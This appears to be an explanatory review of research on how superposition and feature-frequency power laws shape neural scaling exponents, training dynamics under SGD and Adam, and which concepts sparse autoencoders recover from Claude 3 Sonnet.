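Suppose that a model represents the m most frequent features perfectly and ignores the rest. As before, the bias can supply an ignored feature's average value, so the remaining loss is the feature's variance. For strengths between 0 and 2, whose average square is 4/3, this is

4p_i/3 − p_i²

The second term is negligible for rare features, and the total loss is approximately

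L = (4/3) × the sum of p_i over all i > m

If α is above 1 and the number of features is very large, this sum is proportional to m^(−(α − 1)), so the width exponent is α − 1.

At α = 1.2, the exponent is only 0.2. Features beyond rank 100 account for 36% of all activity, and those beyond rank 200 account for 31%. Doubling the width from 100 to 200 therefore reduces the loss by only 13%, and halving the loss requires a model 32 times as wide. The loss falls faster when the number of features is limited, because fewer rare features are left out. With 10,000 features in total, the same doubling would reduce the loss by 21%.

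Other frequency distributions don't give a power law in this regime. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the loss falls exponentially with width. If they fall linearly to zero at rank n, the loss is proportional to (1 − m/n)², which hardly changes until m is a sizeable fraction of n. At α = 1, the loss is proportional to log(n/m), which also isn't a power law.

### Earlier theories with power-law skills

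The idea that a power law in the data causes a power law in the loss is older than this work. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) summarises several such theories. In 2021, Hutter analysed a learner that memorises what it has seen. After D examples, it has usually seen the items with frequency above about 1/D, which are those up to rank about D^(1/α). The items beyond that rank make up a share of the data proportional to D^(−(1 − 1/α)), which is about D^(−0.17) at α = 1.2.

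In 2023, Michaud, Ziming Liu and two colleagues proposed that language models acquire separate skills, and that how often each skill is needed follows a heavy-tailed distribution. If a model has room for K skills and learns the most frequent ones, its loss falls as K^(−(α − 1)). This is the weak-superposition result with skills in place of features, except that K need not equal the width. If K is proportional to the number of parameters, which grows faster than the width, the loss falls faster with width for the same frequency exponent.

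### How overlaps produce a loss of 1/m

When the model represents all n features, the loss comes from interference instead of omission. Its size depends on the squared overlaps between feature directions, whose average has a lower limit. To find it, put all the overlaps between n directions of length 1 into an n by n matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to n. The matrix has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, because the directions lie in m dimensions, and these also add up to n. The sum of all squared overlaps equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when each is n/m. The smallest possible total is therefore n²/m. Leaving out the diagonal and averaging over the remaining entries gives

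(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

or about 1/m when n is much larger than m. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so training can hardly improve on chance by this measure. It can still avoid the unusually large overlaps that some random pairs have.

Guo and colleagues complete the derivation of loss from overlaps for features of equal frequency. When E features are active, the mean squared interference in each output is (4/3)E/m. Thousands of inactive outputs receive this interference, so even small errors would add up to more than the signal. The model therefore needs negative biases that block almost all of the interference. The required bias is −t, where t is about √(2 ln(n/E)) times the typical interference.

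This bias also makes the output of every active feature too low by t. Directions slightly longer than 1 compensate for this on average, but a single length cannot correct both weak and strong signals exactly. For strengths between 0 and 2, the remaining squared error per active feature is t²/4. Multiplying by the number of active features gives a total loss of about

(2/3) E² ln(n/E) / m

Doubling the width halves the loss, while the number of features affects the loss only logarithmically. The formula applies in the limit of many active features, far more dimensions than active features, and far more features than dimensions. Liu and colleagues used E = 1, so the formula is more useful for explaining the 1/m trend in their models than for predicting the exact loss.

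### Which features get more space

Under power-law frequencies, the frequent features end up with directions longer than 1 and small overlaps, while the rare ones overlap more. This is because, when all features are equally important, the loss for inputs with one active feature gives the squared overlap between features i and j a weight of p_i + p_j. The weight is large if either feature is common, so keeping their directions apart lowers the loss considerably. Even a large overlap adds little to the loss when both features are rare.

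A similar comparison explains the lengths of the directions. Lengthening a feature's direction strengthens its own signal but also amplifies the interference in its output. This is worthwhile for a common feature, because its output carries a true signal fairly often. A rare feature's output receives many false signals for every true one, and a longer direction would amplify all of them.

At most m(m + 1)/2 directions in m dimensions can have equally small overlaps, which is about m²/2 for large m. Each direction w_i defines a symmetric m by m matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the product of coordinates a and b of w_i. If all pairs of directions have the same squared overlap, below 1, these matrices are linearly independent. A symmetric m by m matrix has only m(m + 1)/2 independent entries, so there can be no more than that many matrices, and therefore directions. Many widths do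 not allow an arrangement that reaches this limit, and Liu and colleagues found that trained models only approximate such arrangements.

For a language model with a width of 768, the limit is about 295,000, almost six times a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A width of about 316 would be enough for that vocabulary. To represent ten million features, the model would need a width of about 4,500.

### Steep frequency distributions

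The argument for 1/m assumes that the directions are spread roughly evenly over the space. With steeply falling frequencies, the model has reason to give the common features so much room that this no longer holds. In Liu and colleagues' conference slides, the extreme case is an infinite α, where only the first feature ever occurs and the loss is zero at any width. For large but finite α, they tentatively relate the loss to the features that don't fit among the m²/2 well-placed ones:

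L is proportional to the sum of p_i over all i > m²/2

This is the weak-superposition formula with m²/2 in place of m, so its exponent is 2(α − 1). Their toy models approach this exponent when frequencies fall steeply and an exponent of 1 when they are flatter. A single rule that covers both cases is

α_m = max(1, 2(α − 1))

The rule changes at α = 1.5. The table shows how much of the loss remains after the width doubles, if the number of features is unlimited.

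| α | Exponent, weak superposition | Loss remaining | Exponent, strong superposition | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 87% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 71% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 25% |

Strong superposition gives the larger exponent in every row, but its advantage is greatest when α is close to 1, as it is for word frequencies.

Liu and colleagues inferred the toy model's behaviour from experiments and approximations rather than an exact solution. The maximum in their rule is hard to justify. If the loss were the sum of a 1/m term and a term proportional to m^(−2(α − 1)), the term that falls more slowly would dominate in wide models, so the exponent would be the smaller of 1 and 2(α − 1), which is 0.4 at α = 1.2.

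An exponent of 1 at α = 1.2 therefore means that the features beyond rank m²/2 are not lost. They may still be readable with about as much interference as the others, or the model may have no more than m²/2 features. For α above 1.5, the interference among common features must be well below 1/m, because otherwise a 1/m term would reappear at larger widths. The rule may therefore describe a range of widths and not the limit of very wide models. Training models with many more than m²/2 features, over a wide range of m, would distinguish between these possibilities.

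### Full representation without weight growth

Liu and colleagues used weight growth to produce strong superposition, so the 1/m law might describe only models that the optimiser has pushed into strong superposition. Language models usually train with ordinary weight decay, but Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why these models might represent every feature anyway. The first is that the features are sparse, because only a few of the possible tokens matter for predicting the next one. The second is that language models turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which strongly suppresses small errors.

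Guo and colleagues later showed that width alone can move the toy model from one regime to the other. They first tested 10,000 equally frequent features, with 50 active on average. In narrow models, the features split into two groups, one with directions of roughly normal length and the other with directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width increased, the second group shrank and disappeared at a critical width. Above this width, the loss fell approximately as 1/m.

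At the critical width, the interference from representing a feature costs about as much as omitting it. This happens at a width of order

E ln(n/E)

which is 265 for 10,000 features with 50 active. The formula gives only the order of magnitude, because the exact factor depends on how much the strengths vary.

The narrower models still represented more than m features, unlike models with strong weight decay, which represent about m. But the narrower models also leave some features out, so their loss could depend on the data in a similar way. If the number of represented features grows in proportion to m, and the represented features are the most frequent ones, the sum over the unrepresented features again gives an exponent of α − 1.

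Guo and colleagues then tried power-law frequencies with moderate exponents and found that the critical width increased and the loss decreased. Models represented frequent features first and rarer ones as the width grew, and frequent features had longer direction vectors. The lower loss makes sense because the features that are left out or read poorly seldom occur.

The delay may come from the biases. A rarer feature needs a more negative bias, so it becomes worth representing only at a larger width. If the critical width depends on the rarest feature through ln(1/p_i), the delay should be modest. In the earlier example of 10,000 features with E = 1, the rarest feature has a frequency of 0.0001 when all features are equally frequent and about 0.00001 under Zipf's law. The logarithm is 9.2 in the first case and 11.5 in the second, which would raise the critical width by about a quarter.

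### Tests on language models

To connect the toy model with real ones, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They examined the language-model head, the network's last matrix, which has one row of m numbers per token. Projecting the final activation vector onto a row gives that token's score. They used four families of open models (OPT, Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia) and measured the loss on four text datasets.

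All tokens had rows of appreciable length, and the squared overlaps between rows averaged close to 1/m. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent near 1, well below 1.5, so the toy model predicts a width exponent of 1. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, after allowing for a part of the loss that doesn't depend on width.

They also inferred an exponent from Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained in many sizes. The loss of these models falls as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.35, and the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52. Multiplying the two exponents gives a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

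These exponents are much larger than weak superposition would predict if tokens were the features. With α = 1 and 50,000 tokens, the weak-superposition loss is proportional to ln(50,000/m). Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 would then reduce the loss by 17%, whereas an exponent of 0.91 implies 47%, close to the 50% for strong superposition. The comparison is indirect because the toy model minimises squared error, while language models minimise cross-entropy, which measures how little probability they give to the correct token. Liu and colleagues argue that this difference does not change the exponent.

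The measurements of the head are weaker evidence than the loss exponents. The average squared overlap cannot be much lower than 1/m when there are far more tokens than dimensions, and random rows reach 1/m without any training. A newly initialised head would therefore pass both tests. The measurements do rule out a head that fails to represent most tokens or confines them to a small part of the space, which is what weak superposition would look like.

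### Tokens as stand-ins for features

Tokens are only one kind of feature, and Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis covers the head, not the intermediate layers, where a network would represent more abstract properties. They also note that the 1/m prediction assumes the learned directions are spread evenly, which numerical experiments support in the toy model. They conclude that the fit supports an interpretation of the head under these assumptions.

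The distinction matters because the intermediate layers may have a much higher activation density. The head picks out one next token at a time, which resembles E = 1. If an intermediate layer has a million features with 100 active on an average token, E ln(n/E) is about 920, which is within the range of widths of small language models. With ten million features and 1,000 active, it is about 9,200, more than the width of many large ones. The same model could therefore represent every token in its head and still omit many rare features elsewhere. Nobody knows the true number of features, and E cannot be inferred from the number of features active in a sparse autoencoder, because the experimenter often sets that number.

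Feature frequencies inside the network could also fall at a different rate from token frequencies. The slopes measured in sparse autoencoders range from 0.57 to 1.20, all below 1.5, where the rule predicts a width exponent of 1. However, a slope measured in the middle of a curve may not hold in the tail, which falls more steeply in several of these autoencoders.

### Separating width from depth

Larger language models usually have more layers as well as wider layers, so a fit that uses only width attributes the effect of depth to width. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width. If the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52, the number of layers grows as the width to the power 0.52.

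Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, therefore fitted separate terms for width, depth and dataset size to about 200 Chinchilla results. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08, the depth exponent 1.2 ± 0.3 and the data exponent 0.30 ± 0.01. The predicted loss differed from the measured loss by 0.4% on average. They attribute the depth term to layers that do similar work and whose errors partly average out.

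If only depth had reduced the loss, with an exponent of 1.2, the loss in these models would have appeared to fall with width with an exponent of about 0.62. A fit that ignores depth should therefore give a value between 0.62 and 0.98, and the earlier estimate of 0.88 does. This supports 1/m more strongly than the original width-only fits did, although the fit that includes both width and depth assumes that their effects add.

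Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the terms proportional to 1/width and 1/depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, the number of parameters N grows as the cube of the width, so both terms fall as N^(−1/3). This exponent is close to the 0.34 and 0.35 reported for Chinchilla. They fixed the exponents at the predicted values and obtained good fits for three families of models.

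Of these three fits, the evidence for the width exponent comes mainly from the Chinchilla results, which also produced the 0.88 and 0.98 figures. For Pythia, Liu and Gore estimated the width term, the depth term and a constant from only six models, and they acknowledge that the evidence there is less conclusive. In the Farseer models, width and depth are exactly proportional, so their effects cannot be separated.

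### Whether frequencies change the exponent

Liu and Gore propose that current language models share fixed exponents, and that the details of the data mainly change the coefficients. The width term is then c_m/m, where c_m depends on feature frequencies. Under this hypothesis, more uneven frequencies could make a model of a given width better or worse, but doubling the width would still halve this term. The ratio of c_m to the depth coefficient determines the best shape for a model of a given size. With the best shape and the best division of computing power between model size and training data, width accounts for a third of the loss that scaling can remove.

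Their earlier toy model limits how general this can be, because frequencies steeper than α = 1.5 do change its exponent. The language-model results also don't exclude the older theories. The weak-superposition formula gives a width exponent of 0.88 only if features have a frequency exponent of 1.88, far above that of tokens. But if a model's capacity for skills is proportional to its number of parameters, the required frequency exponent is only 1.35. A token exponent near 1 doesn't rule out 1.35 for skills, because the theories that rely on skills don't identify them with tokens.

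A more direct test would be to train models of several widths, with the same depth, on texts whose frequencies fall at different rates. If the exponents are fixed, the loss curves should have the same slope and different heights, while the older theories predict different slopes. Liu and Gore call for measuring the coefficients under controlled changes to the training data, and the same experiments could measure the exponents.

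Enoch and Dohmatob's model is a case in which overlapping directions do not produce a 1/m law. It predicts the next word from the current one. Each word has a fixed random vector, and training adjusts only a linear map from these vectors to predictions, with squared error as the loss. In this model, the width N is shared among words according to

N = the sum over all words i of p_i / (p_i + ν)

where the value of ν makes the two sides equal. Words much more frequent than ν are predicted nearly as well as in a model without a width limit, and words much rarer than ν are hardly predicted at all. The limit on width therefore acts as a gradual cutoff by frequency, although every word has a vector of its own. If α is above 1 and the vocabulary is very large, the rank at the cutoff grows in proportion to N. The loss then falls as N^(−(α − 1)), the exponent of weak superposition.

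For exponents below 1, they prove that the width-limited loss hardly falls as long as the width is a vanishing fraction of the vocabulary. They measured exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 in two collections of text. Solving their equation for an exponent of 0.944 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives a width-limited loss that is 61% of its zero-width value at a width of 768 and 53% at a width of 1,536. Doubling the width therefore reduces this loss by only about 12%.

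The vectors in this model are random, so their average squared overlap is 1/m, as in the strong-superposition models. But the readout here is linear and has no threshold to remove weak interference. Small overlaps therefore lead to a loss of 1/m only if a nonlinear step, such as a ReLU with negative biases or a softmax, filters out most of the interference they cause.

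## The order in which frequent and rare features are learned

Finding out when a model learned each feature requires measurements during training, not just its final loss. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked learning in a toy model whose feature frequencies followed a power law. Without superposition, the model learned common features long before rare ones. With superposition, all features seemed to improve together. Language models fall somewhere in between, partly because of how they are trained.

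### A teacher and a student

The toy model has 1,024 features. The frequency of feature i is proportional to 1/i^a, where a is the frequency exponent (α in earlier formulas). On average, one feature is active at a time, with a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed "teacher" multiplies feature i by i^(−b) to set its target, so rarer features have weaker targets when b is above 0.

A "student" learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to reproduce the teacher's outputs. At each step, SGD uses a fresh sample of inputs to estimate how the loss depends on each weight, and changes the weight in proportion to that estimate.

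Without superposition, the student is a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix B that acts directly on the features. With superposition, a fixed matrix W of random directions, all of length 1, first compresses the features into K dimensions. A K by K matrix B transforms the result, and the transpose of W expands it again:

y = ReLU(WᵀBWx + bias)

Training changes only B and the biases. The student without superposition has neither biases nor a ReLU.

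### Why rare features take longer

If the student without superposition starts near zero, B stays diagonal, and its entry s_i only has to reach the target i^(−b). This entry receives no gradient when feature i is absent. When the feature is present, its mean squared strength is 1/3. On average, therefore,

ds_i/dt = (p_i/3)(i^(−b) − s_i)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The solution is

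s_i = i^(−b) (1 − e^(−p_i t/3))

Each feature approaches its target at a rate proportional to its frequency. At a = 1.1, the feature at rank 1,000 learns about 2,000 times more slowly than the most common one. The loss is half the squared error:

L(t) = (1/6) × the sum over i of p_i i^(−2b) e^(−2p_i t/3)

At time t, the student has learned the features with frequencies well above 1/t and has hardly begun on those well below it. As in Hutter's analysis of memorisation, the boundary is at a rank proportional to t^(1/a), and nearly all the remaining loss comes from beyond it. The terms there fall as i^(−(a+2b)), so their sum is proportional to the boundary rank to the power −(a + 2b − 1), and

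L is proportional to t^(−(a+2b−1)/a)

as long as a + 2b is above 1. With a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is 1/11, or about 0.09. Training ten times as long reduces the loss by only 19%, and halving it takes 2,048 times as long.

These figures assume an unlimited number of features. With 1,024, the exact sum falls faster because the tail of unlearned features is finite. Ten times as much training moves the boundary from rank 8 to rank 66 and reduces the loss by about 53%. A fit can still give an exponent of 0.09, because Chen and colleagues fit a power law plus a constant, and a negative constant can account for the missing tail.

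In the learning they call sequential, all features start at once and differ only in speed, because the equation for s_i contains no other feature. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter sequence, the "Domino effect", in which some skills start to improve just as others are complete. The paper attributes this effect to imbalance between tasks or to skills that build on one another.

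### The exponent with superposition

With superposition, the fitted exponent was about 1 for every combination of a and b that Chen and colleagues tried, and for K = 128, 256 and 512. The losses of the individual outputs also stayed close together and fell at similar rates.

At a = 1.1 and b = 0, an exponent of 1 is more than ten times the 0.09 predicted without superposition. The advantage shrinks as b grows. At b = 0.5, the highest value tested, the formula for the model without superposition gives an exponent of 1 for any a, and above 0.5 it gives more than 1. Frequencies that fall exponentially with rank also give an exponent of about 1 without superposition. An exponent of 1 is therefore not by itself a sign of superposition.

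The result describes only the middle of training, with fits covering t from about 1,000 to 10,000. After that, the loss of the student with superposition levels off at a value that depends on K, while the loss of the student without superposition can keep falling towards zero.

Another limitation is that the embedding W is fixed. Its directions all have the same length, and the student cannot lengthen those of common features or move them apart, as models with trainable directions do. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a trainable W. The exponents were 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99 for the three widths, and the loss was slightly lower. The result therefore does not require a fixed embedding, at least at a = 1.1 and b = 0, the only combination tested with a trainable W.

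### Mixing as an explanation

Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the random embedding, which mixes common and rare features, so each entry of B receives signals from both and the student cannot learn them one at a time. Snapshots of B at t = 1,000 fit this explanation. Without superposition, about 400 diagonal entries had reached their targets and the rest had barely changed, whereas with superposition the learned weights were spread across the whole matrix.

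Mixing alone cannot explain the difference, though. Suppose that K is 1,024 and W only rotates the space, with no ReLU or biases. Each entry of B would then mix many features, and a snapshot of B would look just as full. But WᵀBW would change during training exactly as B did without the rotation, with each feature learned at a rate proportional to its frequency. The difference must come from overlapping directions, the ReLU and biases, or some combination of these. The experiments introduce all of them together, so the results don't show how much each contributes.

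Chen and colleagues also analyse two limiting cases without the ReLU. In the first, groups of features share exactly the same direction. The student learns each group faster because its features' signals add up, but it cannot distinguish features within a group. In the second, they average over random embeddings and find that all of B learns at a single rate, proportional to (1,024/K)². The first case suggests why learning might speed up, and the second why it might become uniform. Neither produces a loss proportional to 1/t, since a single rate gives exponential decay. They say that the exponent of 1 appears only with the ReLU and biases, and leave its origin as an open problem.

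The second case also averages over embeddings, which hides an imbalance in the single embedding that a real student has. At a = 1.1 and K = 512, the compressed inputs vary more than 80 times as much along the most common feature's direction as along an average direction. A student without a ReLU should still learn faster along that direction.

It is also unclear how well the student learns the rare features. The loss of a rare feature's output can fall because the bias blocks interference, even if the feature's own signal is still missing. The total loss does not resolve this, because in the middle of training it is of order 0.01 at a = 1.1 and b = 0, and a model that reproduced the 530 most common features perfectly and ignored the rest would have about the same loss. Measuring each output's error only on inputs that contain its feature would show whether rare features really improve as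 fast as common ones.

### Rare words and the choice of optimiser

Chen and colleagues used SGD, but most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's update by an estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. This could help the model learn rare words, whose weights usually receive small gradients. Kunstner and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2 small on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens to be predicted by frequency and split them into ten groups, each covering about 10% of the text.

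SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten. After 15,000 steps of SGD, the loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training. The same pattern appeared on text not used in training.

To check that imbalance was the cause, Kunstner and colleagues added it to an easy image task. They took the ten classes of handwritten digits, which had about 5,000 images each, and added 10,240 new classes of five images each. The images in the new classes were copies of the digits with a small barcode in one corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, although it learned the barcoded images within 200 steps when they were the only data. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD in some of their experiments.

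The explanation resembles the one for the toy model without superposition. A rare class contributes little to the average gradient, so its weights change slowly. A higher learning rate doesn't solve this, because it would make the updates for common classes unstable. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient and changes every weight by the same amount, so a class's frequency doesn't affect the size of its updates. In Chen and colleagues' model without superposition, sign descent on the full data would make every s_i grow at the same speed. The optimiser alone can therefore make features improve in parallel.

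Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, worked out the size of this effect for a linear model that predicts the next word from the current one. When a is above 1, the loss under gradient descent falls as t^(−(1−1/a)), which is Chen and colleagues' formula with b = 0. At a = 1, the exponent for words, there is no power law. In a large vocabulary of d words, the share of the removable loss that remains after t steps is about

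1 − ln(2t)/ln(d)

For 50,000 words, gradient descent halves this loss in about 110 steps but needs about 8,500 to reduce it to 10% of its initial value. Sign descent with a well-chosen step size reaches 10% in fewer than 300 steps. This advantage depends on the heavy tail. When a is above 1, gradient descent's step count no longer grows with the vocabulary size d, while sign descent's still grows as √d.

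Imbalance does not always slow gradient descent. Kunstner and colleagues found that a linear classifier learned rare and common classes about equally fast when all its inputs were nearly perpendicular to one another. A model normally learns a common class faster because the many examples of that class push the weights in similar directions. When the examples are nearly perpendicular, the model learns each one separately.

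### Later tests of the word-frequency explanation

SGD's difficulty with rare tokens depends on the batch size, the number of sequences processed before each update. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens with different batch sizes. With 1,024 sequences per batch, SGD did worse than Adam on every frequency group, and the gap was largest for rare tokens. With 64 sequences, SGD performed about as well as Adam and had no special difficulty with rare tokens, even though token frequencies were the same at both batch sizes.

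At a fixed number of tokens, the smaller batch allows 16 times as many updates. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD improves greatly with more steps, and that with small batches it can outperform Adam even in models with a billion parameters. Their analysis of sign descent suggests that Adam benefits more from large batches because noise in a small batch often gives a gradient the wrong sign, whereas SGD's early progress depends mainly on the number of steps. This fits with Kunstner and colleagues' finding that their smaller models eventually learned every class under gradient descent. SGD therefore seems to do badly on rare words when training has few steps largely because it learns them slowly.

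Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, found that a heavy-tailed vocabulary is neither necessary nor sufficient for Adam to have a large advantage over SGD. On human DNA, where the five tokens are nearly equally common, the final loss was about 11% higher with SGD than with Adam. They also repeated one of Kunstner and colleagues' tests, which trained an image classifier on heavy-tailed classes. After they modernised the network and limited the size of its gradients, the gap between the optimisers shrank by 93%.

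Still, another of their experiments fits the word-frequency explanation. In a small language model, SGD's loss was 8.5% higher than Adam's. The language-model head and the input embeddings both have separate weights for each token. Using Adam only for the head reduced the difference to 2.6%, and using it only for the embeddings reduced it to 5.7%.

Zhang and colleagues compared average losses, so their results mainly concern why one optimiser beats the other. The results do not show that either optimiser learns rare and common classes at the same speed.

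### Sequential, parallel or mixed

Real language models seem to learn frequent and rare tokens partly in sequence and partly in parallel. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD and Adam both made faster progress on frequent tokens, at both batch sizes. But in Kunstner and colleagues' results with Adam, all frequency groups improved during the same period, so the model starts learning rare words before it has finished learning common ones. SGD with large batches comes closest to the sequential pattern.

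Older studies also found that frequency matters most early in training and among the most common words. According to *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), models first approximate each word's overall frequency and only later learn how its probability depends on context. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) reports that ALBERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, learned the tokens ranked 50 to 99 by frequency sooner than rarer ones. But when it compared tokens ranked 300 to 349 with those ranked 1,550 to 1,599, neither group was clearly learned first, although under Zipf's law the first group would be about five times as frequent. A word's part of speech also affected how soon the model learned it.

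Adam does not fully remove the effect of frequency. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon learns rare classes better than Adam does. Muon is a newer optimiser that spreads each update more evenly over the directions of a weight matrix. In a one-layer model, it provably learns all classes at a balanced rate whatever their embeddings, whereas Adam's errors can differ widely between classes for some embeddings. The geometry of representations can therefore affect how well a model learns rare items, but the result concerns classes and does not test Chen and colleagues' account of superposition.

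Most of this evidence is about words, and features inside the network may follow a different order. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked features across training checkpoints of Pythia models, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints. Detectors for particular tokens gave way to more abstract ones, such as one for nouns formed from verbs, even after accuracy had levelled off. An abstract feature can occur more often than any of the words it covers, so a model may learn a simpler feature first even if it is rarer.

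The overall loss curve does not reveal the order either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, found that the loss of Pythia and Olmo models falls as a power of training time t with an exponent close to 1/3, far from the exponent of 1 in the toy model with superposition. They attribute this to the softmax and cross-entropy. To predict a nearly certain token, a model has to keep increasing its scores. The removable loss falls as 1/β, where β is the scale of the scores, and its gradient falls as 1/β². Gradient descent then makes β grow as t^(1/3), so the loss falls as t^(−1/3), whether or not the data contain a power law. Sequential learning with squared error would give the same exponent if a were 1.5 and b were 0.

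## Concept frequency and what sparse autoencoders recover from real models

A language model can learn a rare feature that a sparse autoencoder fails to find. The most detailed measurements of how common a concept must be to get its own latent come from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the model's middle layer. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

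| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

### The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues looked for a concept's latent by giving the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. A latent for mid-twentieth-century physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would barely count, but one for such physicists in general would not.

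They did this for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and widely varying frequencies. To estimate a concept's frequency, they counted how often its name appeared with a space on either side in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. This measure is rough because it counts the verb "lead" as the metal and misses any name followed by a comma.

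Common concepts almost always had a latent, and very rare ones did not. The chance of finding a latent followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of frequency. This chance reached 50% at a similar frequency in all four categories, and at a lower frequency in larger dictionaries. In each dictionary, that frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, so about one in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and one in 12 million for the largest. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the three curves roughly coincided. By this rule, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

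All three dictionaries describe the same network, so the concepts that only the larger ones found were already in its activations. The threshold in the smaller dictionaries is therefore a limit of the autoencoder rather than the model.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern is related to Zipf's law. If N live latents represent the N most frequent features, and frequencies fall as a power law with exponent α, the threshold should fall as N^(−α). The largest dictionary has about 11 times as many live latents as the smallest, so its threshold should be 11 times lower if α is 1, 4 times lower if α is 0.57, and 19 times lower if α is 1.2. The values 0.57 and 1.2 are the lowest and highest slopes that researchers measured in other autoencoders. The coinciding curves are most consistent with an exponent near 1, provided that each latent represents a different feature.

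The definition of a dead latent makes the figure for the largest dictionary less certain. A latent that fires on one token in 12 million has a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million, so some working latents may have been counted as dead. The error is probably smaller than this suggests, because a latent for a city can also fire on descriptions that don't name the city.

If a latent must be trained on a fixed number of examples of its concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the dictionary. Compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so it grows as the square of the dictionary size. Reaching concepts that occur once in a billion tokens would take about 85 times as many live latents as the largest dictionary had, and about 7,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues estimated for GPT-2 that training data grows only as the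 number of latents to the power 0.6, which would reduce the compute needed. But they measured when the overall loss converged, and the rarest latents have little effect on it.

### What a missing latent shows

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. A missing latent therefore does not show that the model lacks the concept.

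The model may have a direction for every borough, with some too rare for the autoencoder to learn. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that their dictionaries are orders of magnitude short of the full set of features. The model may also identify some boroughs by combining broader features. In their example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The search could also have missed some latents, because it covered only the five strongest on one token.

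The first two possibilities are difficult to tell apart. A classifier trained on the activations could detect the borough in both cases. Finding a borough latent in a larger dictionary would not distinguish between them either, since autoencoders can learn latents for combinations of features.

It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency matters more in the model's training data or in the autoencoder's. Claude and the autoencoders were trained on very similar text, so a concept that was rare in one dataset was rare in the other. If a rare concept has no latent, the model may have represented it weakly, or the autoencoder may have seen too few examples. Training several autoencoders on the same model with different texts can help separate these explanations.

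### The recovery principle

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ran this kind of experiment to test a theory of which features an autoencoder should find. They start from the usual assumption that an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and add two conditions. At most K features are active on any input, all with positive strengths. The directions must differ enough that no two different combinations of up to K features give nearly the same vector. This rules out collisions such as the one between three features at 120 degrees.

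Peng and colleagues prove that such a set of features is hard to replace if the inputs include every combination of K features at sufficiently varied strengths. Any other dictionary that reproduces all the vectors exactly must allow at least K active features per input, or at least 2K if it has fewer directions in total than the original. They therefore call the original features atomic.

An autoencoder usually has fewer latents than there are features, and it reproduces the activations only approximately. The recovery principle covers this case. Suppose that a dictionary has m latents, uses up to K at a time, and has a loss within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It then recovers every feature i for which

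p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the sum of the frequencies of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant that does not depend on m or on the total number of features.

A dictionary containing exactly the m most common features makes an error only when another feature is present, so its loss is at most proportional to T(m). A well-trained dictionary's loss can be higher only by a constant factor. Omitting a feature adds a loss proportional to that feature's frequency, so a well-trained dictionary must contain any feature whose frequency is far enough above T(m). The proof also requires any two features to occur separately often enough, because no autoencoder could distinguish features that always occurred together.

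As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones, which is consistent with the results for Claude.

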